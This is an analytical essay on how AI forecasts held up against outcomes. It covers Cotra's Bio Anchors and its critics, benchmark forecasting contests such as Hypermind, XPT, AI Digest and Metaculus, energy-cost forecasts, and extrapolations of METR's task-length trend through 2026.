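| Algorithmic progress per year | 26–41% | 23–58% | 41–70% | about 200% |

Epoch AI estimated the costs of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The tournament's ranges run from the median low forecast to the median high forecast. Cotra's range for algorithms reflects different assumptions for different anchors. About a third of the experts worked in fields other than AI or catastrophic risk.

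Cotra forecast spending much more accurately than the superforecasters did, although they made their forecasts two years after hers. GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, had already cost more than they expected for the largest run of 2024. If GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a fair measure, her figure of $1 billion was too high by a factor of about 2.5, and theirs was too low by a factor of about 11.

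According to one team's summary of the forecasters' written reasons, those with low estimates started from the cost of current projects and added a modest increase, while those with high estimates followed Cotra in expecting fast growth up to the limits of company budgets. Others thought costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, or expected technology companies to cut back. One used the Chinchilla result to argue that developers were short of text, so GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla.

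The sceptics had good reason to distrust curves. In 2018, OpenAI had published a faster trend than the one Cotra forecast, and one team calculated that it implied a training run costing $0.2–1.5 billion by 2021. GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Cotra succeeded by projecting that spending would keep growing, but judging that it would grow more slowly than OpenAI's trend implied.

Everyone's forecasts of algorithmic progress were too low, and the experts' were slightly closer than Cotra's. The comparison is rough, because the tournament covered only progress in matching AlexNet on ImageNet. One team noted that nobody seemed to have submitted to OpenAI's public leaderboard for that task, and some forecasters with low estimates assumed that nobody would work on it further.

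Hadshar also put the answers into the "Direct Approach", a 2023 model from Epoch AI that resembles Cotra's but estimates the required compute from scaling laws instead of from brains. Epoch AI's own inputs gave a median of 2036. The experts' inputs gave 2052 and the superforecasters' 2065, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly.

The forecasters doubted even these later dates. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly for the chance of a year of 15% economic growth by then, their median answer was 3.75%. For experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. We don't yet know whether the model or the forecasters' overall judgement is closer, but they were far too cautious about the one input whose value is now clearly known.

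### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, which also criticises Moravec, is aimed mainly at Bio Anchors. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. By analogy, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will draw 20 watts. He also notes that Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away, which is a traditional interval for AI forecasts.

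Yudkowsky expected the estimate to be too high because researchers look for methods that need less compute, and over thirty years they would find some that nobody in 2020 could describe. He tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic improvement against the history of Go. At that rate, someone with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go player with 8 to 16 times the computing power of DeepMind's AlphaGo of 2016, which he found absurd.

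That test was aimed at the input that turned out to be wrong. At a threefold improvement a year, ten years of progress comes to a factor of about 59,000, which is much easier to believe. But this suggests that a better number would have answered part of Yudkowsky's objection, whereas he thought the whole method was worthless.

Alexander argues that the change of method Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Developers have mostly got better AI by adding compute and improving the same kind of network, as Cotra assumed. One exception is test-time compute, which lets a model calculate much more before it answers. It sped up progress from 2024, but Alexander considers it too small a change to count as a new paradigm. A critic replied that it was just what Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed how developers turn compute into ability and let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with a much smaller increase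 in training compute than earlier generations had needed. A defender of Cotra answered that test-time compute gave about two years of progress at almost no cost, but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people.

Yudkowsky did not name a year, saying only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He argued that AI would arrive early either because current methods worked quickly or because researchers found better ones. Opinion has moved toward his view, but a forecast of "before 2050" is much easier to get right than a specific date.

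Karnofsky replied at the time that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions Cotra had not made. In a separate defence, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out and valued the method for the limits it sets. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and AI could come sooner by a cheaper route. An early arrival would fit this defence but not the probabilities in Cotra's report, which gave only 8% to the years before 2030.

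nostalgebraist, who had been disappointed by GPT-3, argued that the model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. With enough cheap computing, even imitating evolution becomes affordable. Events have not supported this as the main problem, because Cotra was close on hardware prices and because companies bought much of the extra compute by spending more. But nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about ImageNet and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. Six years later that is the most accurate criticism anyone made of the numbers.

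Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected, rightly, that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times as single fixed numbers. Cotra had published conservative and aggressive settings, but a range of halving times inside the main model would have given more probability to early dates and shown how strongly the result depended on this input.

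### Growth rate or threshold

Alexander thinks that correcting one input, or at most two, would have made the forecast remarkably good, and that the strange anchors hardly mattered. The evolution and lifetime anchors roughly cancel, and the model gives almost the same answer with only a brain-sized network and a horizon of hours to days.

The critic who wrote about test-time compute disagrees. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is close. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically within a factor of five. But a guess with no connection to the answer ruins the result, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. On this view, readers should have doubted the process that produced the other anchors once they saw that one of them mostly counted computation by worms. The critic also points out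 that Kokotajlo, who praised Bio Anchors, kept its structure but replaced its anchors with his own estimate of the compute required.

Kokotajlo has said that changing only Cotra's required compute, to a figure he finds reasonable, moves the median to about 2030. In the simplified example, with growth of 3.6-fold a year, reaching that date takes a threshold almost a million times lower than Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. So a forecaster can reach the early 2030s by correcting the growth rate or by lowering the threshold. Nobody can check the threshold until someone builds transformative AI, so Alexander's claim that the anchors were about right is still a judgement.

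He supports it partly with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. These lengths are growing from hours towards a day, so he rules out the shortest horizons. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, whereas Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs in training before it is possible to tell whether a change to the model helps or hurts. A model could in principle learn from short examples and then complete long tasks.

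### Whether the date was wrong

Alexander writes that a median in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", because most current forecasts for AGI fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 by 2022. Alexander is comparing one forecast with others, some of which come from people who share his methods and assumptions, such as his collaborators on *AI 2027*.

The researcher Matthew Barnett objects that people now judge Bio Anchors against an event it didn't forecast. Cotra forecast a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which is a much higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Barnett still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for that event, and his own median is around 2045. He is right that nothing has refuted the date. Effective compute has not grown at the rate Bio Anchors assumed, but the date could still be roughly right if economic change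 lags far behind AI's abilities.

We can score the first of Cotra's probabilities, an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, at the start of that year. If transformative AI has arrived by then, her Brier score will be 0.85 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who said 50%. If it hasn't, she will score 0.006 and the other forecaster will still score 0.25.

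## Benchmark forecasts by experts, superforecasters and simple extrapolation, 2021 to 2026

Forecasters who predict a benchmark score usually learn within a year or two whether they were right, while those who predict a date such as 2050 may wait decades. Since 2021, several groups have asked experts, superforecasters and volunteers to predict the best score any AI system would reach on a given test by a given day. Most of these contests collected only people's answers, so anyone who wants to compare those answers with a curve has to draw it afterwards.

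### Four forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. His group had recently published one of the four, MATH, which contains 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them.

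| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | classifying images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing each result. The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside these ranges.

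The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Minerva, a Google model, scored 50.3%, and Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the previous record as about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if Google had published a day later. But the forecasters had expected only 21% by June 2023 and 31% by June 2024, so they underestimated progress regardless of the publication date.

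The Hypermind forecasters also had little reason to work hard, since the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the top MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety's members had no limit on their range, but they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50% by 2026, a level the record passed in 2022.

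Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast of 52% for 2025 was surprisingly high. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have predicted even slower progress. *Language models surprised us* (2023) looked for similar advance predictions by other researchers and found none, so we can't check his suspicion.

### The curve in the MATH paper

A scaling curve did worse than the forecasters. Hendrycks, Burns, Steinhardt and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* and measured how scores rose with model size. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3, to solve 40% of the problems. For comparison, a doctoral student in computer science who doesn't like mathematics scored 40%.

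Their scores are enough to reproduce the figure. A model with 0.1 billion parameters solved 5.4% of the problems, and one 15 times as large solved 6.9%. This works out at about 1.28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Going from 6.9% to 40% therefore takes

$$\frac{40-6.9}{1.28}\approx 26$$

further tenfold increases, and multiplying 1.5 billion parameters by 10²⁶ gives roughly 10³⁵. The slope depends on a gain of 1.5 points, or about 75 problems in a test set of 5,000.

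A straight line was also the wrong shape. Benchmark scores usually rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this with the formula

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(C-D)\big)$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha$ sets how steeply scores rise, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. On such a curve, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by a constant factor. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, the same two scores imply a factor of about 1.25 for each tenfold increase. The odds have to grow ninefold to reach 40%, which takes about ten tenfold increases and gives a model of 10¹⁹ parameters.

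The better shape lowers the estimated requirement by a factor of 10¹⁶, but the estimate is still far too high. A 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored about 43%. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes several changes Google made besides size. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it had extra training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The researchers also had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which alone added almost 17 points.

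Hendrycks and colleagues had tried early versions of two of these ideas. Extra training on mathematics exercises helped their smallest model about as much as making it 130 times larger would have. But when a model wrote out its steps before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because mistakes in early steps led to wrong answers. Writing out steps later became one of the main sources of progress, which nobody could have predicted from the curve.

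The paper presented the figure as what would happen if nothing else changed, and said that large gains would need new algorithms. It was partly right about that, since the straight line gives only about 10% for a model of Minerva's full size, 540 billion parameters. But the line was useless as a forecast of the benchmark. The Hypermind forecasters were much too cautious, but they did expect a score above 50% within four years.

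### Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts. He and his research group spent about an hour on them, and he published his reasoning in advance.

He started with the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021 and would reach 85.1% by June 2023 at that pace. On other benchmarks, a large early gain had usually given way to slower progress. He guessed that the pace would fall to 60% of what it had been, which gave a forecast of 71%.

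Steinhardt then estimated how much particular improvements might add. He expected the most from a better way to choose among Minerva's attempts. Within 256 attempts, the 62-billion-parameter version reached the right answer by correct reasoning on at least 68% of problems, so the model could often solve a problem even when its most common answer was wrong. He thought a better method could easily add 8 points and might add 25. He expected about 5 points from more training on mathematics, 3 to 5 from better prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and 4 from dividing compute between model size and training text in line with the Chinchilla result. He doubted that researchers would do all of this within a year, and settled on a median gain of 21 points, which also gave 71%.

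He raised his final median to 73%, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, had a median of 74%. For MMLU he started from 74.2% rather than the record of 67.5%, because Minerva beat the record holder, Chinchilla, on science questions and he thought one model could soon combine their strengths.

| Method | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
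|---|---|---|
| Trend without a slowdown | 85% | 89% |
| Trend with a slowdown | 71% | 85% |
| Named improvements | 71% | 79% |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to the middle. The trend with a slowdown was the most accurate method on MMLU and tied for the most accurate on MATH. But the size of the slowdown was a guess, and without it the trend missed MATH by more than 15 points. Accuracy also depended on the starting point. If the slowed trend starts from the official MMLU record of 67.5%, it gives 78%, 8 points too low.

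Steinhardt later checked his reasons as well as his numbers. The new MATH record came from OpenAI researchers who trained GPT-4 further on its own correct solutions. He estimated that this extra training added 8 points, GPT-4's larger size added 5, its better balance of compute added 4, and its larger supply of text added 2. He had listed most of these sources in advance, but had forgotten that new models would train on more text. Better selection among attempts did add about 10 points in the same research, but it used training data that the forecast's rules excluded.

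Two questions are very little evidence, and Steinhardt would also decide any dispute about the results, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy". OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so some people knew the MMLU answer long before the public did. One Hypermind participant wrote that they had skipped that question for this reason. The Hypermind forecasters as a group do not seem to have known the answer. They could submit forecasts until mid-August, a month after Steinhardt published his, yet for the second year running the MMLU result was far above the range they considered likely.

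### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts underestimated spending on AI training, also included questions about benchmarks. From June to October, its 169 participants, who included experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to four results in AI.

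| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results two and a half times as much probability. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may simply have heard of Minerva sooner. In the first stage of the tournament, when the MATH record had just reached 50% or was about to, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that it would exceed 55% in 2024. The experts' final median for that year was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to anything above 95%. The result on the Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett,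 2021) was 94.8%, at the top of the range the experts thought likely.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

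The institute's summary combines AI with nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, and gives no separate score for the two rules on AI, so this is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it looks. AI benchmark scores change fast, but the institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The two rules would probably have performed very differently on the AI questions. A forecast of no change would have put MATH at about 50% and predicted no AI gold medal at the Olympiad, which is worse than either group of people did. A line that rises by 2.9 points a month from Minerva's score reaches 100% around the end of 2023. Capped at 100%, its forecast for the end of 2024 is about 5 points too high, while the experts' median was about 15 points too low. But this line passes through only two scores, and a line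 drawn a month before Minerva would have been almost flat.

The participants were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. Making every forecast more optimistic would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but worsened the energy ones.

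Accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100, so the results so far are little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

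### The AI Digest survey of 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 responded. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, ranked third among the respondents. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

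The last column of the table covers the respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges should contain the answer.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
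| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of a human expert. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the OSWorld forecast missed by about 13 points, and the figure in the last column may be out of date.

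The largest error on a benchmark was for Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suspects that many relied on their impression that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might also be good at real attacks. Extending the trend would have helped with the first mistake. The second was a misjudgement of how companies behave, like Gwern's prediction that large companies would keep powerful models from the public.

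The RE-Bench answers also give some support to extrapolation. The result fell between 0.9 and 1.2, and people who forecast scores in that range relied more on past rates of progress than the others did. But their numbers differed because they didn't all use the same past data.

The overall median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was accurate partly because two groups made opposite errors. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 25%. The median of the earlier answers was about 30% below the final result, and the median of the later ones was about 10% above it. Epoch AI's analyst had expected a score well above 50% and admits reading too much into the jump.

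Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but they were no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that high scores mean much.

For revenue, a trend was available and many respondents used it. They wrote that the companies' revenue had been growing two- or threefold a year. But the survey's starting figure was out of date, because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion on an annual basis. Even with this better figure and the higher growth rate, the forecast would have been

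$$3\times 6.4 = 19.2$$

billion dollars, more than a third below the result. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold in 2025, so past growth, correctly measured, was still a poor guide. The respondents were also too sure of themselves here, and only 58% of their ranges contained the answer.

Some survey questions had no curve to extend, such as whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Many respondents had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new biological threats, but overlooked how much models could help people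 with basic training.

### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

Earlier forecasts on Metaculus showed a similar gap between benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias.

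Prieto is cautious about the idea that AI improves quickly on tests but slowly in the world. The questions about computing power included the 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers published over six months can depend on conference deadlines. In 2021, an analysis of 64 other Metaculus questions found weak signs of the opposite bias, towards expecting too much progress. A forecaster who corrected for that bias by expecting less progress would have done worse on the benchmarks that followed.

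The tournament's forecasts were not very accurate. Under its scoring rule, a forecaster who considers every value in the allowed range equally likely scores zero, and higher is better. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type. Metaculus says its AI forecasts as a whole "robustly outperform naïve baselines". They do outperform chance, but a trend line would be harder to beat.

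AI Impacts has surveyed many more researchers, and it asks them for dates without giving them a trend. In its 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would outperform people at particular tasks. The median dates were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestseller. ChatGPT could write a passable school essay by the end of 2022, so the essay forecast was probably about four years too late, while the translation forecast was roughly right. How early or late these dates seem depends on how good an essay or a translation has to be, and that standard is easier to set for a benchmark score.

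According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 50% chance to each of two milestones by 2028: AI building from scratch a website that handles payments, and AI writing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task shifted by 13 years, which suggests that researchers react strongly to recent news.

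### Predicting when AI will match the forecasters

In 2026 an extrapolation could be compared with forecasts from several groups of people on nearly the same question: when AI would forecast as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, measures this by comparing AI systems with superforecasters' answers from 2024.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters did better with 0.081. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate at which the 0.02 gap would close in a year and a quarter. The institute forecast that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

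It then put a similar question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who regularly answer new questions about AI. Every group's median date was later, according to results quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

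In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had reached parity. If that is right, the extrapolation was a few months too late, while the superforecasters were off by about two years and the experts by about four. *The copier line* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. The institute reported that one AI system had ranked above the superforecasters for the first time on questions from prediction markets, which it considers the harder test of judgement. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

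Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that AI had not equalled superforecasters in the company's client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus, whose professional forecasters have beaten AI in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the institute created the benchmark and Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasters. The objection matters less for scoring the forecasts, because the panel's question also used the 2024 answers. The extrapolation predicted the benchmark well, but people and AI have not yet had a fresh contest on equal terms, which the institute has promised for the autumn.

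One question asked panel members what share of the panel would choose each possible future. The institute first described the answers as probabilities of those futures, but corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, noticed the mistake in November 2025.

### Experts and models on the cost of energy technology

Energy technology forecasters have much longer records to work with than AI forecasters do. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) checked cost forecasts from experts and from simple models against the actual 2019 costs of technologies such as solar panels and wind turbines.

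The models used two rules. One, a version of Moore's law, assumes that costs fall by the same percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by the same percentage whenever the total amount ever produced doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% (an invented value), a hundredfold increase in total production means 6.6 doublings and leaves a cost of

$$0.8^{6.6}\approx 0.23$$

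or 23% of the original. With Wright's law, a forecaster who wants a date must also predict how much people will build.

Overall, the models did better than the experts. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer to it. But both underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because government policy and growing markets had changed the whole industry. The experts made their forecasts before the outcome was known, while Meng and colleagues produced the models' forecasts afterwards, using only the data available in each earlier year. That is a reasonable test, but people who already know that costs fell steadily are more likely to choose a model that assumes steady declines.

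The study gives the clearest evidence that extrapolating curves can predict better than experts, because it checks both methods' forecasts of the same quantities against known results. Its forecasting models could use decades of prices for solar panels, while Hendrycks and colleagues based their line for MATH on four AI models, all tested in the same year.

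## Forecasts from METR's task-length trend

Energy forecasters can follow one price for decades, but AI models often reach the top of a benchmark's scale within a few years. The next benchmark uses a different scale, so forecasters can't continue the old line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes this problem. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks of very different difficulty in one unit, the time a skilled person needs to finish them. Since 2025 its task-length graph has been the best-known curve in AI forecasting, and several people have forecast how it would continue.

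### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.

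METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and recorded how long their successful attempts took. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. The researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then tried each task about eight times. Longer tasks defeat models more often, and METR describes this with a logistic curve:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

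Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person takes, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that describes benchmark scores. The researchers fit $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's results. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.86 (an invented value) succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

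The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

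Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon without changing the slope much.

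### The forecast of 2025

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, roughly the time a new employee takes to become useful. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. From there, the wait is

$$207\times\log_2 167\approx 1{,}530\ \text{days}$$

which ends in spring 2029. Their own central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% range from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. This range left out possible changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real work, which they said caused most of their uncertainty.

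METR's researchers also noticed that recent models had improved faster. Fitting the trend to only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the forecast date for month-long tasks to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that fit because it was based on seven leading models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, METR's original report gave a possible faster pace, with task length doubling every three to five months.

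### How the curve did

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table shows the horizons forecast for both models using three doubling times. The forecasts for Opus 4.6 start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, and those for Astra start from the 5.3 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

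| Doubling time | Models used to fit it | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours | 14 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 6.2 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 14.8 hours | 48 hours |
| Measured | | about 12 hours | about a work week, or 40 hours |

The 89-day rate predicts Opus 4.6 best, but it is hardly a forecast. METR (2026) published it in January 2026 from data that included Opus 4.5, so only the last ten weeks of the period were new. The main forecast available in 2025 was 3.2 hours, which was almost four times too low and below METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Someone who relied on the tentative doubling time of three to five months would have correctly predicted 5 to 14 hours.

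The test on Astra is fairer, because METR had published all three rates months before. The forecast from the 89-day rate came close, and the other two were too low. The measurement is second-hand and rounded. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes it from a report by The Information about METR's update of November 2026. METR had also added much longer tasks by then, so the measure had changed. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which runs a similar check on METR's trend, warns that even a good match with later models cannot validate the trend beyond those models.

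Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The change from 89 days to 110 might be the start of that slowdown, or it might come from the new tasks. Progress is still much faster than the original trend. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond a work week, so models would reach it around November 2027 even if the doubling time went back to 207 days. That is earlier than any date in the range Kwa and colleagues gave.

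All of these forecasts use the same graph, but changing the range of past models used to fit the trend multiplies the prediction for Opus 4.6 by almost five and moves the forecast date for one-month tasks from 2029 to the end of 2026. In early 2025, seven models were too few to show whether the faster pace would last. Forecasters had to judge that for themselves, and their judgement affected the forecast more than the arithmetic did.

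### Revisions to the measurement

In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved its tests to different software. The doubling time for task length since 2024 fell from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 on the new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. METR attributed the change in trend mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

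In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fit's regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The 89-day rate predates this correction, but the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

The same proportional increase in task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

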